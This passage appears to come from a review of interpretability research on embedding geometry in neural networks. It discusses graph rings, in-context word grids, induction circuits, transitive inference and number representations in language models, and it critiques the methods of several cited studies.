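The ring of 15 shows how this works. As with the months, its eigenvectors are waves around the ring, and Q multiplies a wave with k cycles by cos(24°k). Suppose the starting vectors are long and nearly perpendicular. Each node is then most similar to itself, so P is close to the identity matrix and C multiplies the wave by

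2(cos(24°k) − 1)

This is −0.17 for one cycle, −0.66 for two and −3.96 for seven. All the waves shrink, but the seven-cycle wave shrinks about 23 times as quickly as the one-cycle wave. If the starting vectors are very short instead, the predictions are nearly uniform, and the one-cycle wave grows the fastest.

As the fast waves disappear, neighbours become similar and the model gives them higher probabilities. The slowest wave stops changing when P multiplies it by 0.914, as Q does. This happens on a circle with a radius of about 2.47, where the faster waves still shrink. The circle can therefore persist even if the number of dimensions is not limited.

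The slow waves contain the global information. Ten random steps along the edges multiply the slowest wave by 0.41 and the next by 0.02. The alternating waves also persist, but mainly distinguish odd from even numbers of steps. A table made up of slow waves therefore reflects connections that span many edges, although training supplied the edges one at a time.

This geometry is less exact than a lookup. On the circle of radius 2.47, the model gives each true neighbour a probability of 24%, each node two steps away 5%, and the prompt itself 40%, although it is never a correct answer. Deeper networks can correct this by also using an alternating wave and reversing its sign in the intermediate layers. Along that wave, neighbours lie far apart and nodes two steps apart lie close together, so the layout zigzags. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added an edge from every node to itself, the zigzag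 mostly disappeared.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues' explanation of the dynamics is partly empirical, because it relies on the eigenvectors staying the same throughout training, which they observed in small graphs but didn't prove in general. A bigger gap is that their two-layer model can't hold the usual lookup matrix, so it shows what the geometry looks like and how it can form, but not why a transformer, which could use a lookup, develops a geometry instead. The layouts in transformers resemble those of the simple model but are less tidy. The researchers suspect that transformers store a mixture of lookup and geometry, in proportions that nobody can yet predict.

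### Is weight decay necessary?

Singh reports that networks trained without weight decay never developed the line, whereas Noroozizadeh and colleagues found geometry without it. The latter trained a network with 512 dimensions on the ring of 15 nodes under various conditions:

| Standard deviation of the initial embeddings | Learning rate | Regularisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | None | Geometry |
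| 0.02 | 0.0001 | None | Weaker geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | None | Lookup |
| 1 | 0.1 | None | More geometry |
| 1 | 0.0001 | Weight decay | More geometry, with a zigzag |
| 1 | 0.001 | Dropout (switching off random units during training) | More geometry, with a zigzag |

The scale of the initial embeddings probably explains much of the disagreement. In 512 dimensions, a random vector has a squared length of about 512 if its entries have a standard deviation of 1, but only about 0.2 if they have a standard deviation of 0.02. Long random vectors already work well as labels for a lookup, and training at a low learning rate hardly changes them. Weight decay gradually removes the random part of the embeddings, but there is little to remove if the vectors start very short.

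Singh doesn't state the scale of the initial embeddings. PyTorch, a common software library for neural networks, uses a standard deviation of 1 by default, and the two results would be compatible if Singh kept that setting. Either way, weight decay can't be necessary in general, though most of the evidence for this comes from small graphs, since the networks that learned the large path-star graphs used weight decay.

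Weight decay isn't sufficient either. Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, trained eight-layer transformers with weight decay on graphs of 60 nodes. The transformers memorised the graphs almost perfectly. But the rank correlation between distances in the final layer and distances in the graph was only 0.04 for a chain and for a ring, compared with 0.63 for a small-world graph, which is a ring with additional local links and some random shortcuts.

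Reddy and colleagues attribute the difference to symmetry, because many nodes of a ring are interchangeable. This explanation is doubtful because the chain did as badly as the ring, even though the nodes of a one-way chain aren't interchangeable in the graph. The months also form a circle because their statistics are symmetrical.

Shared answers may be a better explanation. In the main experiments, the edges of the chain and the ring ran in only one direction, so each node had a single answer that it shared with no other node. If the network has separate vectors for inputs and outputs, the ring is a list of 60 unrelated pairs. The inputs can be renamed in any way as long as their answers move with them, so there is no order to learn. In the small-world graph, edges ran in both directions, and neighbouring nodes shared two of their four answers before the random rewiring.

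Reddy and colleagues report that the contrast between the graphs persisted when all edges ran in both directions. But even on a two-way ring, neighbours share no answers. Node 8, for example, leads to 7 and 9, while node 9 leads to 8 and 10. Only nodes two steps apart share an answer, so shared answers link even nodes with even nodes and odd with odd. The networks of Noroozizadeh and colleagues used the same vector for a node as input and as output, which connects the even nodes to the odd ones. One of their small transformers formed a circle even when trained on edges in only one direction.

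## Does the network use the layout that a projection shows?

A language model can develop a layout while it processes a single prompt, even though its weights, including the embedding table, stay fixed. Each layer computes a new vector for every word in the prompt, and that vector depends on the words before it. Researchers can control exactly what the prompt contains, so these layouts are well suited to testing whether a model uses what a projection shows.

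### A grid of words in a prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 everyday words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They took a random walk over the grid, moving one square up, down, left or right at each step, and wrote down the words along the way. The language model Llama-3.1-8B received only this list, which could run to more than a thousand words, and had to predict the next word.

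They averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 words of the prompt and applied PCA. As the walk grew longer, the projection at layer 26 of 32 began to show the grid. When the prompt instead listed random pairs of neighbours from a ring, the projection showed a ring. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" had places on opposite sides. The two words were close together in the projection at layer 6, but on opposite sides by layer 26.

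To measure the change without a picture, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words, a quantity called the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average vector of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs. They defined accuracy as the total probability that the model gave to valid next words. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. They infer that the model first learns the structure of the graph and that the reorganised vectors then allow it to make valid predictions.

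Park and colleagues also tried to move the last word on the map by giving it another word's coordinates on the first two principal components and leaving the rest of its vector unchanged. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68%. They conclude that the components have some causal role but don't fully explain the predictions.

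When the prompt described a ring of weekdays in scrambled order, the first two components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context, the model's predictions followed the new ring rather than the ordinary week.

### Copying as a rival explanation

The grid has 24 edges, and a walk can cross each in either direction, so a 1,400-word walk takes each of the 48 possible steps about 29 times. A model can therefore predict valid next words without a map of the grid, by recalling what followed the current word earlier. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the task on two sizes of grid and marks the context length at which this copying becomes possible.

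Park and colleagues had rejected copying as an explanation because a model that needed to see a word only once or twice would improve along a different curve. This rules out a perfect copier, but not a circuit that copies more reliably with each repetition, which would also improve gradually.

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) proposes a circuit of this kind. A transformer's attention consists of many separate heads. A previous-token head copies information about each word's predecessor into the word's own vector. An induction head then finds earlier words whose predecessor matches the current word, and raises the probability that those words come next. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again.

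Arditi switched off heads of each type and measured accuracy after a long walk:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not given |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Still there |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Disrupted |

Without its main induction heads, the model had a good map but did less than half as well on the task, so the map alone isn't enough.

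#### A map from one round of averaging

Arditi suggests that the map is a by-product of the previous-token heads. In a random walk, a word's predecessor is always one of its neighbours, so each word's average vector comes to contain a share of its neighbours' vectors:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + the average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

Applied once to 16 random vectors, this formula produced a clear grid in the first two principal components.

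A ring of 16 words shows why. The formula multiplies a wave with k cycles around the ring by 1 + cos(22.5°k), which is 1.92 for one cycle and 0 for eight cycles, the fastest wave. Random vectors contain all waves in about equal amounts, so after averaging, the two one-cycle waves have the most variance, about 37%. PCA therefore draws a circle from almost entirely local similarities, as it did for the table of edges in a ring of 15 nodes. On average, the mixed vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.67 for neighbours, 0.17 for words two steps apart and 0 for all others.

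This explanation does not fully account for why the grid appears late, since previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a fuller account, in which attention averages over all the earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours. These averages become more stable with more context, as their error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the position in the prompt. Each further layer averages again, which suppresses the fast waves relative to the slow ones.

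This explains two details that Park and colleagues had noticed. The outer squares of the grid look squeezed because the averages give less weight to words that the walk visits less often, and the energy falls without reaching zero because the slow waves persist. Yang and colleagues assume the pattern of attention, though they find that the types of attention they assume cover over 70% of the connections in Llama-3.1-8B. Their theory explains how the map forms but not whether later layers use it.

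#### Removing the map

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, tested whether the network uses the grid layout by removing the three directions that held most of it. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, whereas removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off 32 copying heads reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the three directions as well reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the layout is a significant part of how the copying heads contribute to performance.

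The comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks. Removing three random directions out of 4,096 hardly affects the differences between 16 words, whereas the words differ most along the first principal components. Removing those components makes the words harder to tell apart, which would also hurt a circuit that only looks up earlier occurrences of a word. Moving a word on the map could also disrupt such a circuit. If the vector for "apple" becomes more like the one for "rock", the circuit may retrieve what followed "rock". Both experiments show that the model uses these directions, but it could be using them to identify words rather than to tell which words are close together.

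### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two explanations by putting two graphs in one prompt. Each stretch of 100 words came from a walk on either a 4-by-4 grid or a ring of 16, and in one version both graphs used the same 16 words. When the context held 1,400 words, half from each graph, PCA of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors showed both graphs in perpendicular subspaces. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that a copying circuit would have produced a blend of the two.

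That doesn't follow, because averaging over neighbours can also produce two separate maps. Number 16 words from 0 to 15, and let one ring join words 1 apart and the other join words 3 apart. If half of each word's predecessors come from each ring, the averaging formula multiplies the wave with k cycles by

1 + ½[cos(22.5°k) + cos(67.5°k)]

This is 1.65 for k = 1, 1.27 for k = 5 and at most 1 for every other wave that PCA can show. The first two components therefore show the first ring. The next two show the second, since words 3 apart are neighbours on the circle for k = 5. The two maps are perpendicular, although no step has inferred that there are two graphs.

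The evidence from accuracy is also weak. Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted curves which assume that the model initially treats complicated graphs as less likely. Listing the grid's edges takes 96 bits and the ring's 64, and the fits suggested that the model needed more evidence for the grid. The grid also took longer to learn as the share of ring walks rose. But prompts with more ring walks contain fewer grid steps, so a model that only copied steps from the prompt would also learn the grid more slowly. In the version with shared words, one fitted parameter reached the limit of its permitted range.

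#### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run. Kowalyshyn and colleagues made 200 pairs of prompts, one from the grid and one from the ring, that ended on the same word. They ran the model on the ring prompt but replaced the vector at the last word with the one from the grid prompt. They then compared the model's average score for the word's grid neighbours with its average score for the ring neighbours. An effect of 0 means the preference for the ring is unchanged, and an effect of 1 means the model prefers grid neighbours as strongly as it does after the grid prompt.

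| Layer of the replacement | Effect | Contrast for grid neighbours not seen next to the word in the ring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The last column was meant to rule out copying, since the ring prompt contains no such steps. But the replacement vector comes from the grid prompt, where the model had probably seen each of those steps many times. A copying circuit could already have put the answer into that vector, especially by layer 30, near the end of the model. Either explanation therefore predicts an effect close to 1.

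#### Steering

To steer the network, they averaged the last word's vectors separately over 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts, subtracted one average from the other, and added multiples of the difference to new ring prompts.

| Vector added, at 5 times its length | Effect |
|---|---|
| Grid minus ring | 0.449 |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.019 |
| Difference computed after shuffling the graph labels | −0.006 |

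The random vector shows that a disturbance of this size doesn't have the effect by itself, and the shuffled labels show that the effect depends on the difference between the two graphs. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it moved predictions the other way, by 0.192. So the model's vectors contain a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt and influences its predictions across many different last words.

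It is less clear that this direction represents the structure of the grid. The effect measures the gap between grid and ring neighbours, so it rises even if the only change is a weaker preference for ring neighbours. If the two original preferences are about equally strong, removing the ring preference is enough to give an effect of 0.5. Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that steering had much less influence on the scores of particular grid neighbours absent from the ring prompt.

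They conclude that copying and a representation of the whole graph work side by side. They infer the whole-graph representation from the perpendicular maps, the steering vector and the patching of unseen steps, and copying from the delayed or incomplete recovery of those steps. They may well be right, but copying plus a signal for which kind of graph the prompt contains could explain all of these results. A more decisive test would leave one edge out of every walk and check whether the model still predicts it from the rest of the grid.

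### Layouts that later questions don't reach

A useful layout should help the network do more than predict the next step. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation deployable if it affects the model's response, and inert if researchers can read it from the model's vectors but the model doesn't use it.

They first gave four open models the same walks in two formats. In one, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The layouts were as good in the second format as in the first, if anything slightly better, but the models predicted valid words reliably only in the first. Longer walks didn't improve the predictions in the second.

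One would expect this from copying. An induction head looks up the current word, but in the second format the markers between message and reply separate the walk's last word from the place where the model has to answer.

In their second task, a few examples after the walk paired words by a rule, such as "two squares down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The open models reached about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid. For the rule "one square down", guessing any word seen next to the given one would score about 30%. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The models' representations of words also reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the walk. Averaging over neighbours could explain this too, because a word in the examples no longer follows one of its neighbours on the grid.

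Lepori and colleagues also tested four models from 2025 that write out their reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates.

A prompt can also state an order directly. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that a scrambled order of the weekdays was the only valid one. They measured the layout at the last position before the answer, using the rank correlation between distances in the model and distances around the ring. In Gemma-31B, this correlation was 0.87 for the stated order and −0.03 for the ordinary week. The difference from Park and colleagues' weekday result may come from the direct statement or from where the layout was measured, since the ordinary order was still present at the weekday's own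 position.

David and Fomin then replaced the vector of the weekday in the question with that of another weekday. Gemma-31B always answered with the day that followed the substituted weekday, in the scrambled order after a scrambled prompt and in the ordinary order after an ordinary one. The model therefore uses the vector to identify the day. As David and Fomin point out, this doesn't show which part of the layout, if any, produces the effect. The model would give the same answers if it simply looked up "what comes after Wednesday" in the prompt.

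Questions about several steps are more informative, because if the model found its answers by rotating around a circle, six steps should be about as easy as one. Gemma-31B was always right about one step in the scrambled order, but its accuracy over one to six steps was 57% when it had to answer immediately. It reached 100% when David and Fomin told it to go through the order one step at a time. For the ordinary week, it answered questions about any number of steps almost perfectly without that instruction.

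### Comparing ranks or following the chain

The familiar week and the scrambled one seem to call for different methods. Russin and colleagues test this idea with transitive inference in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. They distinguish a geometric strategy of comparing stored ranks, as on the line in Singh's networks, from an algebraic strategy of following the stated comparisons from item to item.

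The two strategies predict opposite effects of distance. Suppose each stored rank has random noise with a standard deviation of one rank, and each step along a chain succeeds 95% of the time:

| Distance between the items | Ranks compared correctly | Every step of the chain correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 81% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 74% |

Items that are further apart in the order are easier to distinguish for a learner that compares noisy ranks, but harder for one that works through the order step by step, because each added step can go wrong. Researchers can therefore tell which strategy a learner uses from its answers alone.

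#### Networks, people and language models

Russin and colleagues first trained small transformers to solve many such problems by writing out intermediate steps, and then trained them on adjacent pairs from one fixed order of seven items. When asked about the fixed order with no useful information in the prompt, the networks did better on distant pairs than on close ones. When the prompt gave a new order of unfamiliar items, they did worse on distant pairs and needed more intermediate steps.

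Forty people showed the same reversal. They learned from feedback which of seven pictured objects some aliens preferred, seeing only pairs that were neighbours in the order. When they used the order they had learned, their accuracy rose with the distance between two objects in it, and their response times did not depend significantly on that distance. When the objects were new and the comparisons were in view, accuracy fell with distance and response times rose steeply.

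The language models compared items in familiar orders, such as countries by population, and in new ones, which ranked named people by invented heights. For the new orders, the prompt gave the comparison for every adjacent pair. In 15 of the 18 models that answered immediately, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in the familiar orders and fell with it in the new ones. When allowed to reason in writing, 18 of 19 models needed more text for new orders than for familiar ones, and within the new orders, more for distant pairs than for close ones.

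The strategies compete when the prompt contradicts what a model has learned. When the prompt reversed a familiar order, the small transformers that answered immediately often followed the learned order and scored below chance on non-adjacent pairs. They recovered when they wrote out enough steps. In language models, reasoning improved answers about reversed orders in 98 of 110 combinations of model and topic.

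#### Disrupting each strategy separately

Russin and colleagues tested whether the networks used their stored ranks by finding the direction that encoded rank in the items' vectors and erasing it at every layer. Accuracy on the learned order fell substantially, while answers reached by written reasoning stayed largely intact. They then switched off the two attention heads that attended most to the relevant comparisons in the prompt, which impaired reasoning but not immediate answers about the learned order. Qwen3-32B, a large language model, showed the same pattern with US states ordered by population when they erased its rank direction or switched off 32 of its 4,096 heads.

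This is better evidence than the removal of the word grid that a network uses the layout. Erasing rank left the networks unable to compare familiar items directly, but they could still find the items in the prompt and reason about them. If the erasure had mainly made the items harder to tell apart, the networks should have had trouble with those tasks too.

The strategies also seem to compete during learning. While a network was learning a fixed order, Russin and colleagues switched off the heads that read the prompt, and the network later did better on non-adjacent pairs from that order. They compare this result with an earlier experiment in which people did better on new pairs after learning under midazolam, a drug that impairs explicit memory. That experiment had only 11 people in each group.

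A model can need a layout for one kind of question and not for another. Qwen3-32B needs its rank direction to compare the populations of two states from memory, but not to work out an answer from comparisons in the prompt. Someone who tested the model only on the second task could wrongly conclude that it never uses the direction.

It is less clear why the models don't turn a new list of comparisons into ranks before answering. They process the whole list before the question, and the word grids show that they can form layouts from a prompt. If they had used such a layout here, distant pairs should have been easier. Russin and colleagues suggest that a model with a fixed number of layers may be unable to work out a long order in one pass, or that models rarely learn how to do so during training.

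## What a missing or faint pattern shows

A network can also answer correctly when a projection of its embedding table shows no recognisable layout. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained a four-layer transformer to compute the remainder when aᵇ is divided by c, where a and b can be as large as a million and c is at most 100. The network receives numbers in base 1,000, so 750178 becomes the two symbols 750 and 178. The best version got about 80% of the test questions right. Accuracy rose in jumps. For the divisors 23, 46, 69 and 92, it went from 20% to 100% within the same 25 training epochs, which suggests that the network had learned something that multiples of 23 have in common.

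Africa and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the symbols 1 to 100 on the first two and three principal components, before and after the jump. They coloured the points by parity, smallest prime factor, remainder after division by 5 and several other properties, including whether the number was a multiple of 23. No property produced clear clusters. After the jump, the points had mostly moved closer to the centre.

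The researchers judged this by eye, from at most three components. The symbols also have several roles, since "23" can be the divisor, the answer, or one part of a or b. A layout that suits only one of these roles may account for little of the variance.

In activation patching, the attention heads of the last layer were enough to match the full network's accuracy on questions where aᵇ is already smaller than c. But c is at most 100, so only 15 powers with a base and exponent of at least 2, such as 2⁵ and 9², are small enough. The network could have memorised these, so the result is weak evidence of how it finds remainders.

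### Structure in later layers

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence of structure in later layers. Its networks receive examples of a rule z = ax + by modulo 29, but not the values of a and b, and have to apply the rule to new values of x and y. Multiplication modulo 29 becomes addition if one writes each nonzero number as a power of 27. For example, 2 is 27¹⁵ and 3 is 27¹⁹, so their product is 27³⁴. The powers repeat every 28 steps, so 27³⁴ is equivalent to 27⁶, which leaves the remainder 6.

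In two-layer networks, the embedding table arranges the numbers by these exponents, with even exponents on one circle and odd ones on another. In a four-layer network, the first three components of the table showed no such pattern, yet the network was much better at rules absent from training. Its circles appeared in the output of a second-layer attention head. He et al. think this head does what the two-layer network splits between its table and a first-layer head. They infer this from the projections and did not test it by switching the head off.

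The embedding table doesn't need a layout as long as it keeps the symbols apart. These networks have 29 symbols and 512 dimensions, so the rows of a random table E are almost certainly linearly independent. For any desired layout T, there is then a matrix W with

E W = T

Multiplying a random table E by a single matrix W can therefore turn it into a circle or a line. Training still has to find W, but E need not show any sign of it. The exponentiation network has about 1,000 symbols but only 256 dimensions, so multiplying its table by a matrix can't produce every possible layout.

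### Patterns with little variance

A pattern can also be faint but easy to interpret. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, the first four components of the embedding table hold only about 15% of the variance, yet the first two sort the symbols by their bit patterns. The fourth also has an approximate formula. With the bits numbered from 0 to 7, it follows

(2b₁ + b₂ + 2b₅ + b₆) − (b₀ + 2b₃ + b₄ + 2b₇)

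Whether 15% is a small share depends on the size of the table. In a random table with n symbols and d dimensions, the largest component holds about (√n + √d)²/(nd) of the variance, which is 0.9% for 256 symbols and 1,024 dimensions. The trained table's first component holds 5.1% and its fourth holds 2.4%, both well above chance. Much of the remaining variance keeps the 256 symbols distinguishable, which is necessary for predicting exact outputs.

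An order can be too faint for PCA to find but strong enough for the network to use. Suppose 100 numbers have vectors with 1,000 random coordinates, each of variance 1. Each vector also has a term along a direction u that increases steadily with the number and has variance θ across the numbers. According to random matrix theory, the first component starts to line up with u only when θ exceeds √(1,000/100), or about 3.2. If θ = 2, the PCA projection doesn't show the order. But a later layer that has learned u can read off a coordinate whose correlation with the true order is √(θ/(1 + θ)), or about 0.82.

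### Number tokens in language models

Early results for language models looked like simple number lines. In *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) examined eight versions of ALBERT, an older family of models. The numerals from 0 to 20 and the corresponding words formed two separate clusters, and values increased in the same direction in both. The numerals from 1 to 100 formed a horseshoe. In all eight versions, the words "hundred", "thousand", "million", "billion" and "trillion" were in the right order on the first principal component. By chance, five words would be in ascending or descending order in one model out of 60 on average.

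Larger numbers were closer together, which Wennberg and Henter interpret as a roughly logarithmic scale. But the spacing along a horseshoe is a poor guide to distances in the full space. They also suggest that the spacing may result from how often numbers appear in text.

#### A probe that expects waves

Others had tried to read exact values from newer models, mostly with linear probes, and the low accuracy suggested that the models represented numbers imprecisely. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, showed that the low accuracy came from the probes. They studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have one symbol for each whole number from 0 to 999.

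The probe describes each number by a fixed list of sines and cosines. It maps the embeddings and the lists into a shared 100-dimensional space, using a learned matrix for each, and chooses the number whose list best matches the embedding. Because the sines and cosines are defined for every number, the probe can identify numbers that were not in its training data. It identified held-out numbers almost perfectly in nearly all the models, and scored 0 on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings.

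The exception was OLMo 2 32B. Its embeddings showed little sign of waves, and the probe read them poorly. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. The much smaller OLMo 2 1B has the wave pattern but got 22% of additions and 28% of subtractions wrong. So a wave pattern in the embedding table is neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate arithmetic with numbers below 1,000.

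Within a single model, the pattern does seem to matter. The probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999 in Llama 3 1B. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these four numbers to fit the waves, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

OLMo 2 32B may form waves in later layers, as the four-layer network forms its circles, or it may encode numbers in some other way. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) followed the waves through the layers of six models, but they left out models with more than 30 billion parameters, which excludes OLMo 2 32B.

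The choice of tool hid information in another case. Language models split long numbers into several symbols. A wave probe applied to the internal vector at the last symbol recovered the preceding symbol with 99% accuracy. TunedLens, a general-purpose tool that translates internal vectors into predicted words, reached only about 50% accuracy on earlier parts of a number and recovered nothing from more than two symbols back.

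#### Text-embedding models

In *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously*, Davies, Nzoyem Ngueguin and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI that turn a whole text into one vector. For decimals between 0 and 1, a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates predicted the value with an R² of at least 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the first principal component held only 3–29% of the variance. When the data included negative whole numbers, this component mostly separated negative from positive numbers. Davies and colleagues conclude that the models don't represent numbers as continuous values and that the other components act as noise.

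The first component's low share of the variance doesn't support the conclusion that the embedding is discontinuous. An embedding is continuous if numbers close in value have similar vectors, and the smooth curve for 0 to 99 discussed earlier has this property even though its first component holds only 19% of the variance. In the Voyage model, the first component predicted positive decimals with an R² of 0.92–0.97 while holding 25–29% of the variance. A test of continuity would compare the distances between vectors for neighbouring numbers with the distances between vectors for numbers far apart.

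### Ten digits and twelve months

Singh searched the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B for number lines like those of the small comparison networks, using the ten digits, the twelve months and a set of adjectives for size. Because a language model has many other things to encode, Singh also considered the second and third components. The first component mainly separates "0" from the other digits, so the digits' order appears on the second, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The months reached 0.41.

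As before, shuffled names show what chance would produce. With n symbols, the quantity

t = r √((n − 2)/(1 − r²))

approximately follows Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives the probability of a correlation at least as strong as r, in either direction:

| Symbols | Correlation | t | Probability on one component | Probability as the best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
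| 10 digits | 0.81 | 3.91 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 12 months | 0.41 | 1.42 | 0.19 | nearly 0.5 |

The order of the digits is therefore probably not due to chance, but shuffled labels would often give a result as good as the one for the months.

Even for the digits, this test doesn't show that the embeddings encode a number line. Small digits are more common than large ones in many kinds of data (Benford's law), so a component that reflected only digit frequency would also put them roughly in order. Singh didn't test whether changing the component affects the model's answers.

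Singh also fitted a linear probe for rank to each of the three sets of symbols. The probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the model has no general axis for order. This evidence is weak because, with about ten examples in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, noisy estimates of a single shared direction could also be nearly perpendicular.

### A score that suits a circle

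Singh attributes the low score for the months to the calendar being a cycle. Correlation with a straight ranking is indeed the wrong score for a circle. If n symbols lie evenly on a circle, the coordinate of symbol i on one axis is cos(2πi/n + φ), where φ depends on how the axis is turned. The highest correlation with the numbers 0 to n − 1 that any φ allows is

r_max = √6 / (√(n² − 1) · sin(π/n))

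This is 0.79 for twelve months and approaches √6/π, or about 0.78, as the number of symbols grows. Other angles give lower values, down to zero, as with the hexagon earlier.

The squared correlations of a circle's two axes add up to r_max², so the better axis scores at least r_max/√2, which is 0.56 for the months. If 0.41 was the best score among the first three components, as Singh's procedure suggests, no two of them contain a clean calendar circle, so the low score is not a sign of a cycle either. Singh gave the model each month's name without context, which may have distorted the layout, as it did for "May" in Gemma.

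For short cycles, even a perfect circle can fail a test against chance:

| Symbols on a perfect circle | Correlation on the better axis | Correlation that chance exceeds 5% of the time on one axis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.58 to 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.56 to 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.55 to 0.78 | 0.20 |

The score is even lower for circles on which consecutive numbers aren't neighbours. For a wave with k cycles, sin(πk/n) replaces sin(π/n) in the formula. Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113 used several circles, one of which has 35 cycles, so its correlation with numerical order is at most 0.03.

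A better score is the share of a component's variance that a sine and a cosine of the symbols' positions explain together. For both axes of a perfect circle this is 100%, however they are turned. With shuffled labels, the probability of a share of at least x is

(1 − x)^((n − 3)/2)

A component therefore needs a share of about 49% for twelve months, or 78% for seven weekdays, before chance becomes less likely than 5%.

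A stricter test is to leave one symbol out of the fit. Štefánik and colleagues fitted a wave probe to eleven months and tested whether it could identify the remaining one. In the best results for each of six models, the probe identified 11 of the 12 months and, in the same test with weekdays, 6 of the 7 days. The one it missed was always the first in the list, even when they reversed the list so that December came first, so the failure on January was a fault of the probe.

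### When an absence is evidence

If a plot of the leading components shows no recognisable pattern, then none of the properties examined dominates the variance of the embedding table. If the network still performs well, the task does not require such a pattern in those components. The information may still be elsewhere in the table. To conclude that it is absent, a researcher needs a suitable probe that fails on held-out symbols from this table but is known to work on a comparable one.

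Fu, Zhou and colleagues come close to this standard in *Convergent Evolution* (2026). They trained different kinds of networks, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text, then used linear probes to read remainders from the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 for the remainder after division by 10 (the last digit). An LSTM, an older type of network, stayed near 0. The same probe worked for the transformer, which was trained on the same text, so neither the probe nor the text can explain the LSTM's failure. The LSTM's embedding table evidently doesn't contain the last digit in a form a linear probe can read.

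A plot of frequencies would have suggested the opposite, because the LSTM's embeddings had a stronger wave with period 10 than the transformer's. The LSTM's average embedding was different for each last digit, but the individual embeddings were so spread out around these averages that the groups overlapped.

A missing wave is more informative. Fu and colleagues show that if a table contains no wave that repeats every T numbers, the average embedding is the same for every remainder after division by T. Logistic regression, the method they used, then cannot beat chance, because its best weights are all zero when the averages are equal. Their conclusion that no linear probe can beat chance is slightly too strong. Suppose three even numbers have the coordinates −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, but a linear probe that labels negative coordinates even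 and positive ones odd is right for four of the six.

Linear probes of the transformer's embedding table were also near chance at predicting remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9. Such probes can find properties like these when they are present, as Ryskina and Knight's classifier did for multiples of 3, so the table probably doesn't encode them linearly. Later layers could still compute them.

The absence of a pattern at some periods doesn't show whether there is one at others. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on sums of up to 999, with one symbol for each number. One run learned to answer unseen sums, yet probes of its embedding table were near chance for every remainder tested. Ordinary addition doesn't require those remainders, since no sum in the data wraps round. When longer numbers took up several symbols, each symbol of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, apart from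 carrying. Probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were then nearly perfect.
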